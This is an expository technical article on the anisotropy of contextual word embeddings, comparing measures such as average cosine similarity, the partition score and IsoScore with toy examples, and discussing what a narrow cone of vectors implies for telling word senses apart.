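# Anisotropy of contextual embeddings and whether it limits the separation of word senses

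## Contextual embeddings, word senses and the question at issue

A language model represents each word it processes as a long list of numbers, called a vector, and researchers commonly judge how similar two words are by the angle between their vectors. In many models, this angle is small for almost any pair of words, even unrelated ones. This tendency of vectors to point in similar directions is called anisotropy, and it has led some researchers to doubt that the vectors can separate the meanings of an ambiguous word.

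### From tokens to contextual embeddings

Much of the research concerns two models, BERT (released by Google in 2018) and GPT-2 (released by OpenAI in 2019). Both are transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer cuts a text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each token in a fixed table. Each layer in turn then computes a new vector for every token, mixing in information from the vectors of other tokens in the text. The base version of BERT has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, so one occurrence of a word has 13 vectors, counting the starting one. If the model splits a word into pieces, researchers usually average the pieces' vectors.

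In the sentences "She opened an account at the bank" and "They pulled the canoe up onto the bank", the word "bank" starts with the same vector from the embedding table. The two vectors then diverge as the model's layers mix information from "account" into one and from "canoe" into the other. A contextual embedding is the vector computed in this way for one occurrence of a word at a given layer.

Older methods such as word2vec and GloVe produce static embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every sentence. Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2018), in *From Word to Sense Embeddings*, explain that using one vector for both the rodent and the computer device meanings of "mouse" pulls the unrelated words "rat" and "screen" towards each other. Contextual embeddings can avoid this problem in principle because each occurrence of a word has its own vector.

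The context that goes into a word's vector depends on the model. BERT uses the words on both sides, while GPT-2 uses only those that come before. In "The bank was steep and muddy", GPT-2's vector for "bank" therefore cannot reflect "steep and muddy". For that reason alone, it may fail to separate the two meanings of "bank", however the model's vectors are distributed.

### The geometry needed

Write a vector as $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_d)$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. Three quantities compare two vectors:

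- The dot product multiplies them coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results: $x \cdot y = \sum_i x_i y_i$. The length of a vector is $\lVert x \rVert = \sqrt{x \cdot x}$.
- Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by both lengths: $\cos(x, y) = \dfrac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert y \rVert}$. It depends only on direction, and runs from −1 (opposite) through 0 (at right angles) to 1 (the same direction).
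- Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two points: $\lVert x - y \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - y_i)^2}$.

For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 24, both lengths are 5, the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96 and the distance is about 1.41.

Three more quantities describe a whole cloud of $N$ vectors $x^{(1)}, \ldots, x^{(N)}$:

- The mean is the centre of the cloud: $\mu = \frac{1}{N} \sum_n x^{(n)}$.
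- The variance of a coordinate is its average squared deviation from the mean: $\frac{1}{N} \sum_n (x_i^{(n)} - \mu_i)^2$.
- The first principal component is the direction along which the cloud varies most: $u_1 = \arg\max_{\lVert u \rVert = 1} \frac{1}{N} \sum_n \left( u \cdot (x^{(n)} - \mu) \right)^2$. The next one is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to it, and so on.

A cloud of embedding vectors is isotropic if its vectors point evenly in all directions, and anisotropic if they don't. It can be anisotropic because its mean lies far from the origin, so all the vectors share a common part (a mean offset), or because a few principal components account for most of its variance.

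### Word senses

A word sense is one of the meanings of a word, usually as a dictionary lists it. The standard list in this field is WordNet, an English lexical database. Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar report that about 83% of its roughly 155,000 words have only one sense. But frequent words tend to have several, and the verb "run" has more than 40.

Linguists distinguish homonymy, where a word's meanings are unrelated (a river bank and a savings bank), from polysemy, where they are related. "Study" is polysemous because it can mean the activity of investigating something or the document that reports the results. Any method that relies on context should find the meanings of homonyms easier to separate, because they appear among quite different words, whereas the two meanings of "study" can occur in nearly the same sentence.

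To test whether vectors reflect senses, researchers need text in which each word's sense is labelled. The usual source is SemCor, a corpus with about 226,000 word occurrences that annotators have labelled with WordNet senses. These labels are not fully reliable. WordNet separates "week" meaning any seven consecutive days from "week" meaning seven days starting on a Sunday, and it divides "however" into two senses. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, gave three professional lexicographers 363 test items whose labels a panel of language models had disputed. All three chose the same sense for only 124 of them. Because the items were selected for their disputed labels, the figure is little evidence about WordNet labels in general. Still, when vectors fail to separate two WordNet senses, experts may not reliably separate them either.

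### Three kinds of test

Word sense disambiguation (WSD) means choosing, from a fixed list, the sense that a word has in a given sentence. Two methods are common with embeddings. The nearest-neighbour method averages the vectors of all SemCor occurrences that carry a given sense label, then assigns each new occurrence to the sense whose average vector is closest. The other method trains a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the label from the frozen embeddings. Guessing at random among *k* senses is right one time in *k*. Always choosing the word's most frequent sense is a more demanding baseline, which scores between 59% and 62% in the tests by Philippov and colleagues, depending on the version of the labels.

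The best systems now score far above that. GPT-5.5 reached 95.6% on the corrected labels, and about 98.7% when the scoring merged closely related senses. Some language models can therefore tell senses apart in practice. But GPT-5.5 had the candidate definitions in its prompt and picked one by number, so its score is not evidence about the geometry of its internal vectors.

The Word-in-Context test (WiC) does not use a list of senses. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2018) took pairs of example sentences from dictionaries and similar resources, and the task is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in both. The "bed" of a river and the "bed" one sleeps in make a negative pair. A "two-hour window of clear weather" and an "expanded window" for catching thieves make a positive one. Half the pairs are positive, so guessing scores 50%. Any static embedding also scores 50%, because it represents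 the word identically in both sentences.

Four human annotators who saw no sense definitions averaged 80%, with individual scores between 79% and 82%. The pairs they judged excluded those with closely related senses. On a sample of the excluded pairs, annotators scored 57%, barely better than guessing.

One way to solve WiC with embeddings is to disambiguate the word in each sentence by nearest neighbour and compare the two answers, as *LMMS Reloaded* (2021) does. A more direct way is to compute the cosine between the word's two contextual embeddings and answer "same" if it exceeds a threshold. With vectors from BERT-large, this second method scored 65.5%, well below the annotators. The gap does not by itself show that anisotropy was the cause. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados tuned the threshold on separate data, so it could suit whatever range the cosines fell in, and uniformly high cosines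 would not by themselves have lowered the score.

Part of the shortfall on WiC-style tests may arise because the tests provide no list of senses. In *WiC is Not WSD*, Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026) built a new WiC-style test set from WordNet examples and gave it to several open language models as written questions. Annotators then re-examined 140 of the models' errors and sided with the model in 76 of them. Often the model had interpreted both sentences correctly but divided the word's meanings differently from the dictionary.

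Sense induction uses labels only for scoring. The researcher collects many occurrences of a word, clusters their vectors and treats each cluster as a sense. Lexicographers tend to work in a similar way, gathering examples of a word's use and sorting them into groups. Abdine, Kamal Eddine and colleagues (2022) illustrate the method with "bank" in *Word Sense Induction with Hierarchical Clustering and Mutual Information Maximization*. The word's vectors from 3,000 Wikipedia sentences, computed with RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, fall into five clusters.

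*In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved* (Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch, 2026) scores clusterings with F-B³. For each occurrence of a word, this measure considers how much of its cluster shares its true sense and how much of that sense is in the cluster. F-B³ has no natural chance level, so trivial solutions serve as baselines. On data from SemCor, putting every occurrence in its own cluster scored 24.1 out of 100, and putting all occurrences of a word in a single cluster scored 73.6. Clustering BERT-large vectors scored 71.1, which is below the single-cluster baseline.

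No fully unsupervised method that Mosolova and colleagues tried beat the single-cluster baseline. That baseline is strong because many words have only one sense in a sample of ordinary text, and an algorithm that splits them loses points. The algorithm also has to guess how many senses there are. Scores generally rose when the researchers took that number from Wiktionary, an online dictionary, which suggests that some of the failure comes from the clustering rather than the vectors.

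### Where the worry came from

The first warnings concerned static embeddings. Mimno and Thompson (2017), in *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*, examined one of the training methods behind word2vec. The method keeps two vectors for each word, one as a word and one as context. Every training step moves a word's vector towards the context vector of a word that occurs nearby, and away from the context vectors of several randomly drawn words, called negative samples. Early in training, the negative samples outweigh the real neighbour, which pushes the two sets of vectors to opposite sides of the space and leaves the word vectors in a narrow cone.

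Mimno and Thompson found that raising the number of negative samples from 1 to 15 made the word vectors align more closely with their mean. GloVe, trained on the same text without negative sampling, showed no such pattern, so word vectors do not necessarily form a cone.

More surprisingly, the cone seemed to matter little. A standard test of word vectors is how well their similarities correlate with human ratings of word pairs. When Mimno and Thompson subtracted the mean from all vectors, that correlation went from 0.283 to 0.271 on one set of pairs and from 0.556 to 0.575 on another. They concluded that the vectors' concentration "does not appear to affect performance" and left the explanation to later work.

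Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, came to a more worrying view. They found that the mean vector was between a sixth and a half as long as the average word vector in the static embeddings they tested. Once they had subtracted it, a handful of directions out of 300 still held much of what remained, and the top two largely reflected how frequent a word is. Their remedy has three steps:

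1. Subtract the mean $\mu$ from every word vector $v(w)$, giving $\tilde{v}(w) = v(w) - \mu$.
2. Compute the principal components $u_1, \ldots, u_d$ of the centred vectors.
3. Remove the top $D$ of them: $v'(w) = \tilde{v}(w) - \sum_{i=1}^{D} \left( u_i \cdot v(w) \right) u_i$.

As a rule of thumb, $D$ is about $d/100$, or three components for 300 dimensions. Removing the strongest components goes against the normal practice of removing the weakest as noise.

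The method improved the results, though unevenly. The correlation with human ratings of sentence similarity rose from 49.2 to 56.8 for GloVe (on a scale where 100 is perfect), but only from 60.9 to 61.5 for word2vec. Most word-similarity scores also improved. The one exception was GloVe's score on the oldest and smallest set of pairs, which fell by more than two points. These results do not really contradict those of Mimno and Thompson, who removed the mean but not the principal components. Mu and Viswanath also ran a preliminary experiment in which a neural network given the raw vectors learned to subtract the mean by itself, so a defect that distorts direct comparisons between vectors may not harm a network that processes them further.

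Neither study could address word senses, because a static embedding has only one vector per word. The question became pressing when Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, reported narrow cones in the contextual embeddings of BERT and GPT-2 as well. Bihani and Rayz (2021), in *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)*, concluded that this put earlier findings about word senses in doubt if they rested on raw cosines. A cosine of 0.9 normally means that two vectors are very similar, but if randomly chosen words average 0.95, it means that the two are less similar than an average random pair.

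### The argument and the three questions inside it

Pushed to its end, the worry becomes an argument in four steps:

1. A model's contextual embeddings lie in a narrow cone.
2. The cosine similarity between any two of them is therefore high.
3. Two occurrences of a word in different senses therefore look alike.
4. The model, or anyone who uses its vectors, therefore cannot tell the senses apart.

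Bihani and Rayz do not take the fourth step. They call for adjusting cosines by the random average, which assumes that the adjusted values still carry information. The third step is also less secure than it appears, because cosines can all be high and still differ. If pairs with the same sense regularly score 0.97 and pairs with different senses 0.95, the senses are still distinguishable.

The fourth step conflates three questions that need different evidence. The first is whether the vectors contain sense information at all. A probe that predicts senses in new sentences shows that they do, even if no single similarity score would have revealed it. The second is whether cosine similarity reflects that information. This matters to anyone who searches or clusters text by cosine, and applying a threshold to cosine similarity on WiC tests it directly. The third is whether the model itself uses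 the information when it predicts words. A transformer's layers multiply the vectors by learned matrices and do not need to compute the cosine between two embeddings, so the model may use sense information that cosine similarity fails to show. A successful probe does not prove that the model uses the information either, because a classifier can pick up a pattern that the model's later layers do not use. Testing this requires changing the vectors inside the model and checking whether its predictions change.

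If cosine similarity separates two senses of a word, or if the model's predictions depend on how its vectors differ between those senses, then the vectors must contain information that distinguishes them. The vectors may also contain this information, and the model may use it, when cosine similarity fails to separate the senses.

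## How anisotropy is measured, and what each measure misses

The two most common measures of anisotropy can lead to opposite conclusions about the same vectors, because the term refers to two separate properties, a mean offset and unequal variance across directions.

Take a cloud of $N$ vectors in $d$ dimensions with mean $\mu$, and let $\lambda_1 \ge \ldots \ge \lambda_d$ be its variances along its principal components. The average squared length of the vectors is the sum of two parts:

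$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \lVert x^{(n)} \rVert^2 = \lVert \mu \rVert^2 + \sum_i \lambda_i$$

The first part comes from the mean offset, and the second from the spread of the vectors around their mean. The offset is large when the first part dominates. The variance is unequal when a few of the $\lambda_i$ make up most of the second part. Either can occur without the other, as two toy clouds show:

- The offset cloud has four points: (11, 0), (9, 0), (10, 1) and (10, −1). Its mean, (10, 0), accounts for 100 of the average squared length of 101. Around that mean the variance is 0.5 in both directions, so the spread is perfectly even.
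- The line cloud has a large number of points, half at (1, 0) and half at (−1, 0). Its mean is the origin, so it has no offset, but all its variance lies along one axis.

### Average random cosine

The commonest measure, which Ethayarajh used to find the narrow cones in BERT and GPT-2, is the mean cosine similarity between randomly chosen word occurrences. Over all pairs in a cloud it is

$$A = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \cos(x^{(i)}, x^{(j)})$$

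Of the six pairs of points in the offset cloud, one has a cosine of 1, four have 0.995 and one has 0.980, so the average is 0.993. In the line cloud, about half the pairs have a cosine of 1 and half have −1, so the average is 0. By this measure, the offset cloud is extremely anisotropic despite its perfectly even variance, and the line cloud is isotropic although it occupies a single line.

For large $N$, the average random cosine $A$ is almost exactly $\lVert \bar{u} \rVert^2$, where $\bar{u}$ is the mean of the vectors after each is scaled to length 1. It therefore depends only on how strongly the vectors point in one common direction. A value near 1 means that nearly all of them lie in a narrow cone, but a value near 0 is compatible with a ball, a disc or a line centred on the origin. Middling values are ambiguous too: an average of 0.5 could mean that every pair is 60 degrees apart, or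 that 71% of the vectors are identical and the rest point evenly in all directions.

Subtracting the mean usually brings the average cosine close to 0. But if three quarters of the points on a line are at 1 and a quarter are at −3, their mean is 0 and their average cosine is 0.25. Rudman and Eickhoff (2023) therefore slightly overstate the effect in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* when they say that the average cosine will be 0 for any cloud of points centred on the origin.

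Average cosine similarity can be estimated from few pairs. In *IsoScore*, Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021) drew 250,000 pairs and found contextual embeddings much less anisotropic by this measure than earlier studies had. They attributed the gap to noise, because some of those studies had used as few as 1,000 pairs. But cosines lie between −1 and 1, so the standard error of an average over 1,000 independent pairs is at most about 0.03, regardless of the number of dimensions. A large gap more likely comes from the choice of text or words. For example, sampling from running text draws "the" and "of" far more often than sampling from a word list.

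Readers also have to check whether a high score means isotropic or anisotropic. Rudman and colleagues report one minus the absolute value of the average cosine similarity, so a high cosine score in their graphs means isotropic.

### The partition score

A second measure grew out of a theory of static embeddings. Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, modelled a text as the product of a slowly drifting vector $c$ that represents its current topic. At each step, word $w$ appears with probability proportional to $\exp(c \cdot v(w))$, where $v(w)$ is its word vector. Turning these quantities into probabilities means dividing by their sum over the vocabulary, the partition function:

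$$Z(c) = \sum_w \exp(c \cdot v(w))$$

Arora and colleagues proved that if the word vectors point evenly in all directions, $Z(c)$ is nearly the same for almost every topic vector. Mu and Viswanath turned this result into a score, although later papers often credit the score itself to Arora and colleagues:

$$I = \frac{\min_{\lVert c \rVert = 1} Z(c)}{\max_{\lVert c \rVert = 1} Z(c)}$$

The score runs from 0 to 1, and isotropic vectors score 1. No formula gives the minimum and maximum of $Z$ over all directions, so Mu and Viswanath evaluated $Z$ only along the eigenvectors of $V^\top V$, where each row of the matrix $V$ is a word vector. These eigenvectors are perpendicular and include the directions along which the word vectors extend most and least from the origin.

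Expanding the exponential shows what the score responds to:

$$Z(c) = N + N\,(c \cdot \mu) + \frac{1}{2} \sum_w (c \cdot v(w))^2 + \ldots$$

The second term varies with direction if the vectors have a nonzero mean, and the third varies if they extend further in some directions than in others, so the score mixes the two properties. Mu and Viswanath's post-processing, which removes the mean and the top principal components, raised the score from 0.7 to 0.95 for word2vec and from 0.065 to 0.6 for GloVe. We can't tell from these figures alone how much of the rise came from each step.

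On the offset cloud, the eigenvectors are the two axes, and the score is $e^{-10}$, or about 0.00005. The true minimum lies in the direction (−1, 0), opposite one of the eigenvectors. Including that direction would give a score of $e^{-20}$, so the shortcut overstates the score by a factor of 22,000.

Another problem is that the score depends on the cloud's scale. For the line cloud, the score is 0.65 with points at ±1, 0.995 at ±0.1 and 0.00009 at ±10, even though the shape is the same. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues, 2026) groups this score with cosine similarity as independent of magnitude, but in this example the score changes with magnitude.

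The score is still in use. *SemPA* (2026) applies it to sentence embeddings but describes the eigenvectors of $V^\top V$ as those of the covariance matrix, which is true only if the mean has been subtracted first. Kulkarni and colleagues computed the score for a model's fixed table of output vectors but not for its contextual embeddings, reasoning that a limited sample of contexts cannot reflect the geometry of the whole space.

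### Shares of variance and effective rank

The next two measures describe how variance divides among directions. The simpler one is the top component's share of the variance, $\lambda_1 / \sum_i \lambda_i$, or the combined share of the top few components. The top component's share is 0.5 for the offset cloud, the lowest possible value in two dimensions, and 1 for the line cloud.

This holds only if the researcher subtracts the mean first. Ethayarajh used the formula $\sigma_1^2 / \sum_i \sigma_i^2$, where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the matrix of vectors, without centring the vectors. Singular values measure how far a cloud extends from the origin along successive perpendicular directions. For centred vectors, $\sigma_i^2$ is $N\lambda_i$ and the two formulas agree. For the uncentred offset cloud, Ethayarajh's formula gives 402/404 = 0.995 instead of 0.5, because the first direction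 captures the mean.

The top component's share also contains no information about how the remaining variance divides. Effective rank uses the whole set of singular values. Kulkarni and colleagues, who rely on it in their comparison of 108 models, define it as

$$R = \exp\left( -\sum_k p_k \log p_k \right), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values, after they are normalized to sum to 1. If $k$ singular values are equal and the others are zero, the effective rank is $k$. Researchers often divide it by the number of dimensions to get a fraction.

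This formula can give a very different effective rank if shares of variance, $\lambda_k / \sum_j \lambda_j$, replace shares of singular values. A third toy cloud, the spike cloud, is an example. It has 768 dimensions and is symmetric about the origin. One principal component holds half its variance, and the other 767 share the remaining half equally. Its effective rank is 708 with shares of singular values and 55 with shares of variance, because squaring the singular values increases the weight of the largest one. A paper that reports an effective rank therefore has to state which version it used.

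### IsoScore

Rudman and colleagues define isotropy as a property of the variance alone. A cloud is isotropic if its variance is the same in every direction, which means that its covariance matrix is a multiple of the identity matrix. Their measure, IsoScore, runs from 0 to 1 and takes five steps:

1. Run a principal component analysis and collect the variances in a vector $\lambda = (\lambda_1, \ldots, \lambda_d)$.
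2. Rescale this vector to length $\sqrt{d}$: $\hat{\lambda} = \sqrt{d}\,\lambda / \lVert \lambda \rVert$. The vector of all ones, $\mathbf{1}$, has the same length and represents perfect isotropy.
3. Compute the isotropy defect, $\delta = \lVert \hat{\lambda} - \mathbf{1} \rVert / \sqrt{2(d - \sqrt{d})}$. The denominator is the largest possible distance, which occurs when one component holds all the variance, so $\delta$ lies between 0 and 1.
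4. Convert the defect into a number of dimensions, $k = (d - \delta^2 (d - \sqrt{d}))^2 / d$. This is the number of equal-variance dimensions that would produce the same defect.
5. Rescale to the range from 0 to 1: $\mathrm{IsoScore} = (k - 1)/(d - 1)$.

The procedure reduces to a much simpler formula. Since $\hat{\lambda}$ and $\mathbf{1}$ both have squared length $d$,

$$\lVert \hat{\lambda} - \mathbf{1} \rVert^2 = 2d - 2\,\hat{\lambda} \cdot \mathbf{1} = 2d - 2\sqrt{d}\,\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\lVert \lambda \rVert}$$

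Dividing by $2(d - \sqrt{d})$ gives $\delta^2$, so the bracket in step 4 equals $\sqrt{d} \sum_i \lambda_i / \lVert \lambda \rVert$. Squaring it and dividing by $d$ leaves

$$k = \frac{\left( \sum_i \lambda_i \right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} = \mathrm{PR}, \qquad \mathrm{IsoScore} = \frac{\mathrm{PR} - 1}{d - 1}$$

PR is the participation ratio, a standard estimate of how many components share the variance. Published figures agree with this result. For one of Rudman and colleagues' test clouds, with variances of 1.8 and 0.2, the formula gives 0.22, and they measured 0.216 on a random sample. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, lists IsoScore and PR divided by $d$ as separate measures of 19 models, and the two never differ by more than 0.002.

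For the offset cloud, PR is 2 and IsoScore is 1. For the line cloud, PR is 1 and IsoScore is 0. The table below gives all the measures for the three toy clouds, with the last three columns computed after centring.

| Cloud | Average cosine | Partition score | Top component's share | Effective rank | IsoScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | 0.993 | 0.00005 | 0.5 | 2 of 2 | 1 |
| Line | 0 | 0.65 | 1 | 1 of 2 | 0 |
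| Spike | 0 | depends on scale | 0.5 | 708 of 768 | 0.004 |

Some papers use the name "IsoScore" for a different formula. Kulkarni and colleagues give one based on entropy, which equals $\log k / \log d$ when $k$ of $d$ dimensions have equal variance and the rest have none. For 28 of 768 dimensions, this formula gives 0.50, while the original gives 0.035.

### The case against the older measures

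Rudman and colleagues ran six tests on artificial point clouds whose correct score follows from their definition. They compared IsoScore with the average cosine, the partition score, the top components' share of the variance (rescaled for the number of dimensions), and an estimate of intrinsic dimension (the dimension of the surface on which the points lie). IsoScore passed every test.

| Test | Artificial cloud | Measures that failed |
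|---|---|---|
| Changing the mean | 10 dimensions with equal variance; each coordinate's mean rises from 0 to 20 | Cosine, partition |
| Changing the scale | 5 dimensions with equal variance, which rises from 1 to 25 | Cosine, partition |
| One large variance | 10 dimensions; one variance rises from 1 to 75 while the others stay at 1 | Cosine, intrinsic dimension, variance share |
| Rotation | 2 correlated dimensions, turned by 120° and 240° | Partition |
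| Dimensions used | 25 dimensions, of which 1 to 25 have equal variance and the rest have none | All four |
| Mixture | 1,000 points on a line in 3 dimensions, plus up to 150,000 from a round cloud | Cosine, variance share |

The average cosine fails the first test because it changes when only the mean moves, and it fails the third because it stays the same when one variance grows to 75 times the others. The fifth test shows why IsoScore is easy to interpret. If $k$ of $d$ dimensions have equal variance, IsoScore is exactly $(k-1)/(d-1)$, so it rises linearly with $k$.

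The other three tests are weaker evidence. The scale test used clouds with a mean of 3 in every coordinate. If the mean had been zero, the average cosine would have stayed at 0 at every scale, so its failure here largely repeats its failure in the first test.

The partition score's failure in the rotation test looks like a calculation error. Rotating a cloud of points also rotates the eigenvectors of $V^\top V$, so the dot products between points and eigenvectors stay the same and the score should not change. For a cloud with variances of 1.8 and 0.2, it should be about $e^{-0.8} = 0.45$ at any angle. Rudman and colleagues obtained 0.445 before the rotations but 0.673 and 0.669 after them, which are almost exactly the values given by evaluating $Z$ along directions 30 degrees from the true eigenvectors.

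In the mixture test, Rudman and colleagues wanted a score of 0.5 when half the points came from the line and half from the round cloud. But IsoScore also depends on the variance along the line. If the round cloud has a variance of 1 in each direction, a line with a variance of 3 gives 0.5, but one with a variance of 100 gives 0.02.

More fundamentally, the conclusion drawn from the tests depends on how isotropy is defined. Rudman and colleagues conclude that the average cosine "is not a measure of isotropy", which follows if isotropy concerns only the variance. Ethayarajh used the word to mean an even distribution of directions, and by that definition the offset cloud is plainly anisotropic. The tests show that the two measures capture different properties, but not which property matters for word senses.

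### What IsoScore leaves out

The mean offset affects cosine comparisons of raw embeddings but not IsoScore. All the points in the offset cloud look nearly identical by cosine, yet the cloud's IsoScore is perfect. Real models show the same mismatch, as in the figures below from Parupudi, who measured vectors for whole sentences.

| Model | Average cosine | IsoScore | Largest coordinate's share of variance |
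|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 0.002 | 0.411 |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 0.029 | 0.084 |
| E5-large | 0.696 | 0.118 | 0.002 |
| BERT | 0.549 | 0.064 | 0.015 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.466 | 0.004 | 0.032 |
| all-MiniLM-L12 | 0.019 | 0.393 | 0.004 |

Average cosine similarity and IsoScore can rank two models' anisotropy in opposite order. E5-large, a model built to produce sentence embeddings, has a higher average cosine than Mistral-7B, a general language model, which indicates that E5-large is more anisotropic. But its IsoScore is also about 30 times higher, which indicates that it is much less anisotropic.

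Meyer and Buys (2026), in *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*, found that average cosine and IsoScore can also change separately during training. They trained nine language models further on text in ten African languages, with a penalty for high cosines between tokens. The average cosine in the final layer fell by 0.18 to 0.69, depending on the model, while IsoScore changed by at most 0.011.

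A low average cosine is also an unreliable guide to how well cosine works. Parupudi tested how closely cosine and 18 other formulas matched labels for the similarity of sentence pairs. For E5-large and the nine other models whose variance was well spread, the best alternatives improved on cosine's rank correlation with the labels by only 0.001 on average. E5-large's average cosine of 0.7 evidently did not create a problem that a different formula could fix. For the nine models with concentrated variance, the average gain was 0.055. The largest coordinate's share of the variance correlated with this gain at 0.95, compared with 0.69 for the average cosine and about 0.55 for IsoScore. Much of that difference comes from one extreme model, GPT-2, and the measures are closer when the correlation uses ranks. These results are for sentences, so they only suggest what happens with word senses.

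IsoScore is also very sensitive to the largest component of the data. If one component accounts for a share $p$ of the variance, the participation ratio cannot exceed $1/p^2$. GPT-2's largest coordinate accounts for 41% of the variance, which caps the ratio at about 6 out of 768 even if the rest is spread evenly over the other dimensions. Rudman and colleagues suggest reading IsoScore as roughly the fraction of dimensions that a cloud uses evenly. But the spike cloud's score corresponds to four dimensions, although the cloud varies in all 768 and varies equally in 767 of them. The smaller components may therefore carry a great deal of information, including information about word senses, even when IsoScore is near zero.

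Finally, IsoScore needs enough points. A sample of $N$ points varies in at most $N - 1$ directions, so a small sample from a round cloud looks uneven. Rudman and Eickhoff showed this with samples from a 768-dimensional cloud whose true score is 0.86. IsoScore came out too low unless the points clearly outnumbered the dimensions, which led them to develop a more stable version, IsoScore*. For data that roughly follow a normal distribution, the size of the error is easy to estimate:

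$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{sample}}} \approx \frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{true}}} + \frac{1}{N}$$

In Rudman and Eickhoff's example, 700 points would give a score of about 0.44, half the true value. But if the true participation ratio is 20, 5,000 points give an estimate of 19.9, however many dimensions there are. The sample has to be large compared with the participation ratio, which is often small for language models. Meyer and Buys used 5,000 tokens per layer for models with up to 4,096 dimensions, which would be too few for a nearly isotropic cloud but is probably enough for a very uneven one. But tokens from the same sentence are not independent, so the effective sample size is smaller than the token count.

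### The whole cloud or its parts

All these measures can describe the whole cloud of embeddings (a global measurement) or one part of it, such as a cluster, a sentence or the occurrences of a single word (a local measurement). Global and local results can differ sharply. Suppose two round clusters of equal size in 768 dimensions each have a variance of 1 in every direction, and their centres are 20 units apart. Each cluster has an IsoScore of 1. Together they have an IsoScore of 0.09, because the gap between the centres adds a variance of 100 along one direction. If the clusters were two senses of a word, the low score would result from their separation.

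Mickus and Attieh (2024), in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, argue that this conflict is general, and that a set of embeddings cannot both be isotropic and contain well-defined clusters. They adjusted embeddings step by step to suit a linear classifier in four labelling tasks. Embeddings with the same label moved closer together, and IsoScore fell. The correlation between IsoScore and a standard measure of cluster quality ranged from −0.81 to −0.98.

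The general claim is too strong. Replacing each point of the offset cloud with a tight cluster of a thousand points gives four clear clusters and an IsoScore of almost exactly 1. The score that clustered data can reach depends on the number of clusters relative to the number of dimensions. If $k$ clusters shrink to single points, they vary in at most $k - 1$ directions, so IsoScore cannot exceed $(k-2)/(d-1)$. This limit is 0 for a word with two senses, but it doesn't apply to a whole vocabulary with more words than dimensions. Well-separated senses can therefore make the cloud of one word's occurrences anisotropic without making the whole embedding space anisotropic.

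Mickus and Attieh also cite earlier work that found that contextual embeddings form clusters, and that embeddings are more isotropic within clusters than across the full set. This led some researchers to correct anisotropy separately in each cluster.

Local measurements based on cosine are common as well. Ethayarajh defines the self-similarity of a word as the average cosine between its own occurrences, and then subtracts the average random cosine for the same layer. If a word has $m$ occurrences with vectors $x^{(1)}, \ldots, x^{(m)}$, the adjusted value is

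$$\mathrm{SelfSim}^*(w) = \frac{1}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \cos(x^{(i)}, x^{(j)}) - A$$

Anisotropy-adjusted self-similarity measures how much more similar the embeddings of a word's occurrences are to each other than the embeddings of random words are. It averages over all of the word's occurrences regardless of sense, so it cannot show whether occurrences with the same meaning lie closest together.

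*Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation* (2026) instead measures isotropy within single sentences, partly by the average cosine distance between their tokens. Multilingual models were less isotropic than monolingual ones, especially in later layers. But a contextual model mixes a sentence's context into every token's vector, so high cosines within a sentence may reflect shared content rather than a cone that contains the whole vocabulary. The figures are therefore not comparable with an average over random words.

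### What a paper needs to report

A statement such as "layer 11 has an anisotropy of 0.6" has no definite meaning by itself. To interpret it, a reader needs the following:

- The formula and the direction of the scale, since papers use "isotropy", "effective rank" and even "IsoScore" for more than one calculation.
- The treatment of the vectors beforehand, above all whether the researchers subtracted the mean, standardised the coordinates or scaled the vectors to length 1.
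- One figure for the mean offset and another for the inequality of variance. The average cosine with the participation ratio would do, and the top component's share would show whether a single direction is responsible for a low ratio.
- The model, the layer and the text, along with the method of choosing words. Sampling from running text favours frequent words, and averaging over a word's pieces changes its vector.
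- The number of vectors, and for the average cosine the number of pairs. Repeating the calculation with half the sample is an easy check on whether a participation ratio has settled.
- The set of vectors that the figure describes: the whole vocabulary, a sentence, a cluster or one word. For a claim about senses, the most useful comparison is between occurrences of the same word, with the average cosine for same-sense pairs reported separately from that for different-sense pairs.

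## What a narrow cone implies mathematically for separating senses

A mean offset pushes all cosines towards 1 but doesn't change how separable a word's senses are. A high-variance direction unrelated to meaning is more harmful because it can make cosine similarity rank pairs of occurrences in the wrong order. The toy examples and calculations below follow from the definitions rather than the literature, unless a source is named.

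### A mean offset compresses cosines

Suppose that each occurrence of a word has a vector $m + a$, where $m$ is an offset shared by all vectors and $a$ is a component that varies between occurrences and is at right angles to $m$. The cosine between two occurrences is

$$\cos(m+a,\, m+b) = \frac{\lVert m \rVert^2 + a \cdot b}{\sqrt{\lVert m \rVert^2 + \lVert a \rVert^2}\,\sqrt{\lVert m \rVert^2 + \lVert b \rVert^2}}$$

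If $m$ is much longer than $a$ and $b$, this is approximately

$$1 - \frac{\lVert a - b \rVert^2}{2 \lVert m \rVert^2}$$

The numerator is the squared Euclidean distance between the two occurrences, because subtracting one vector from the other cancels $m$. A longer offset therefore brings all cosines closer to 1, but pairs that are further apart still have lower cosines.

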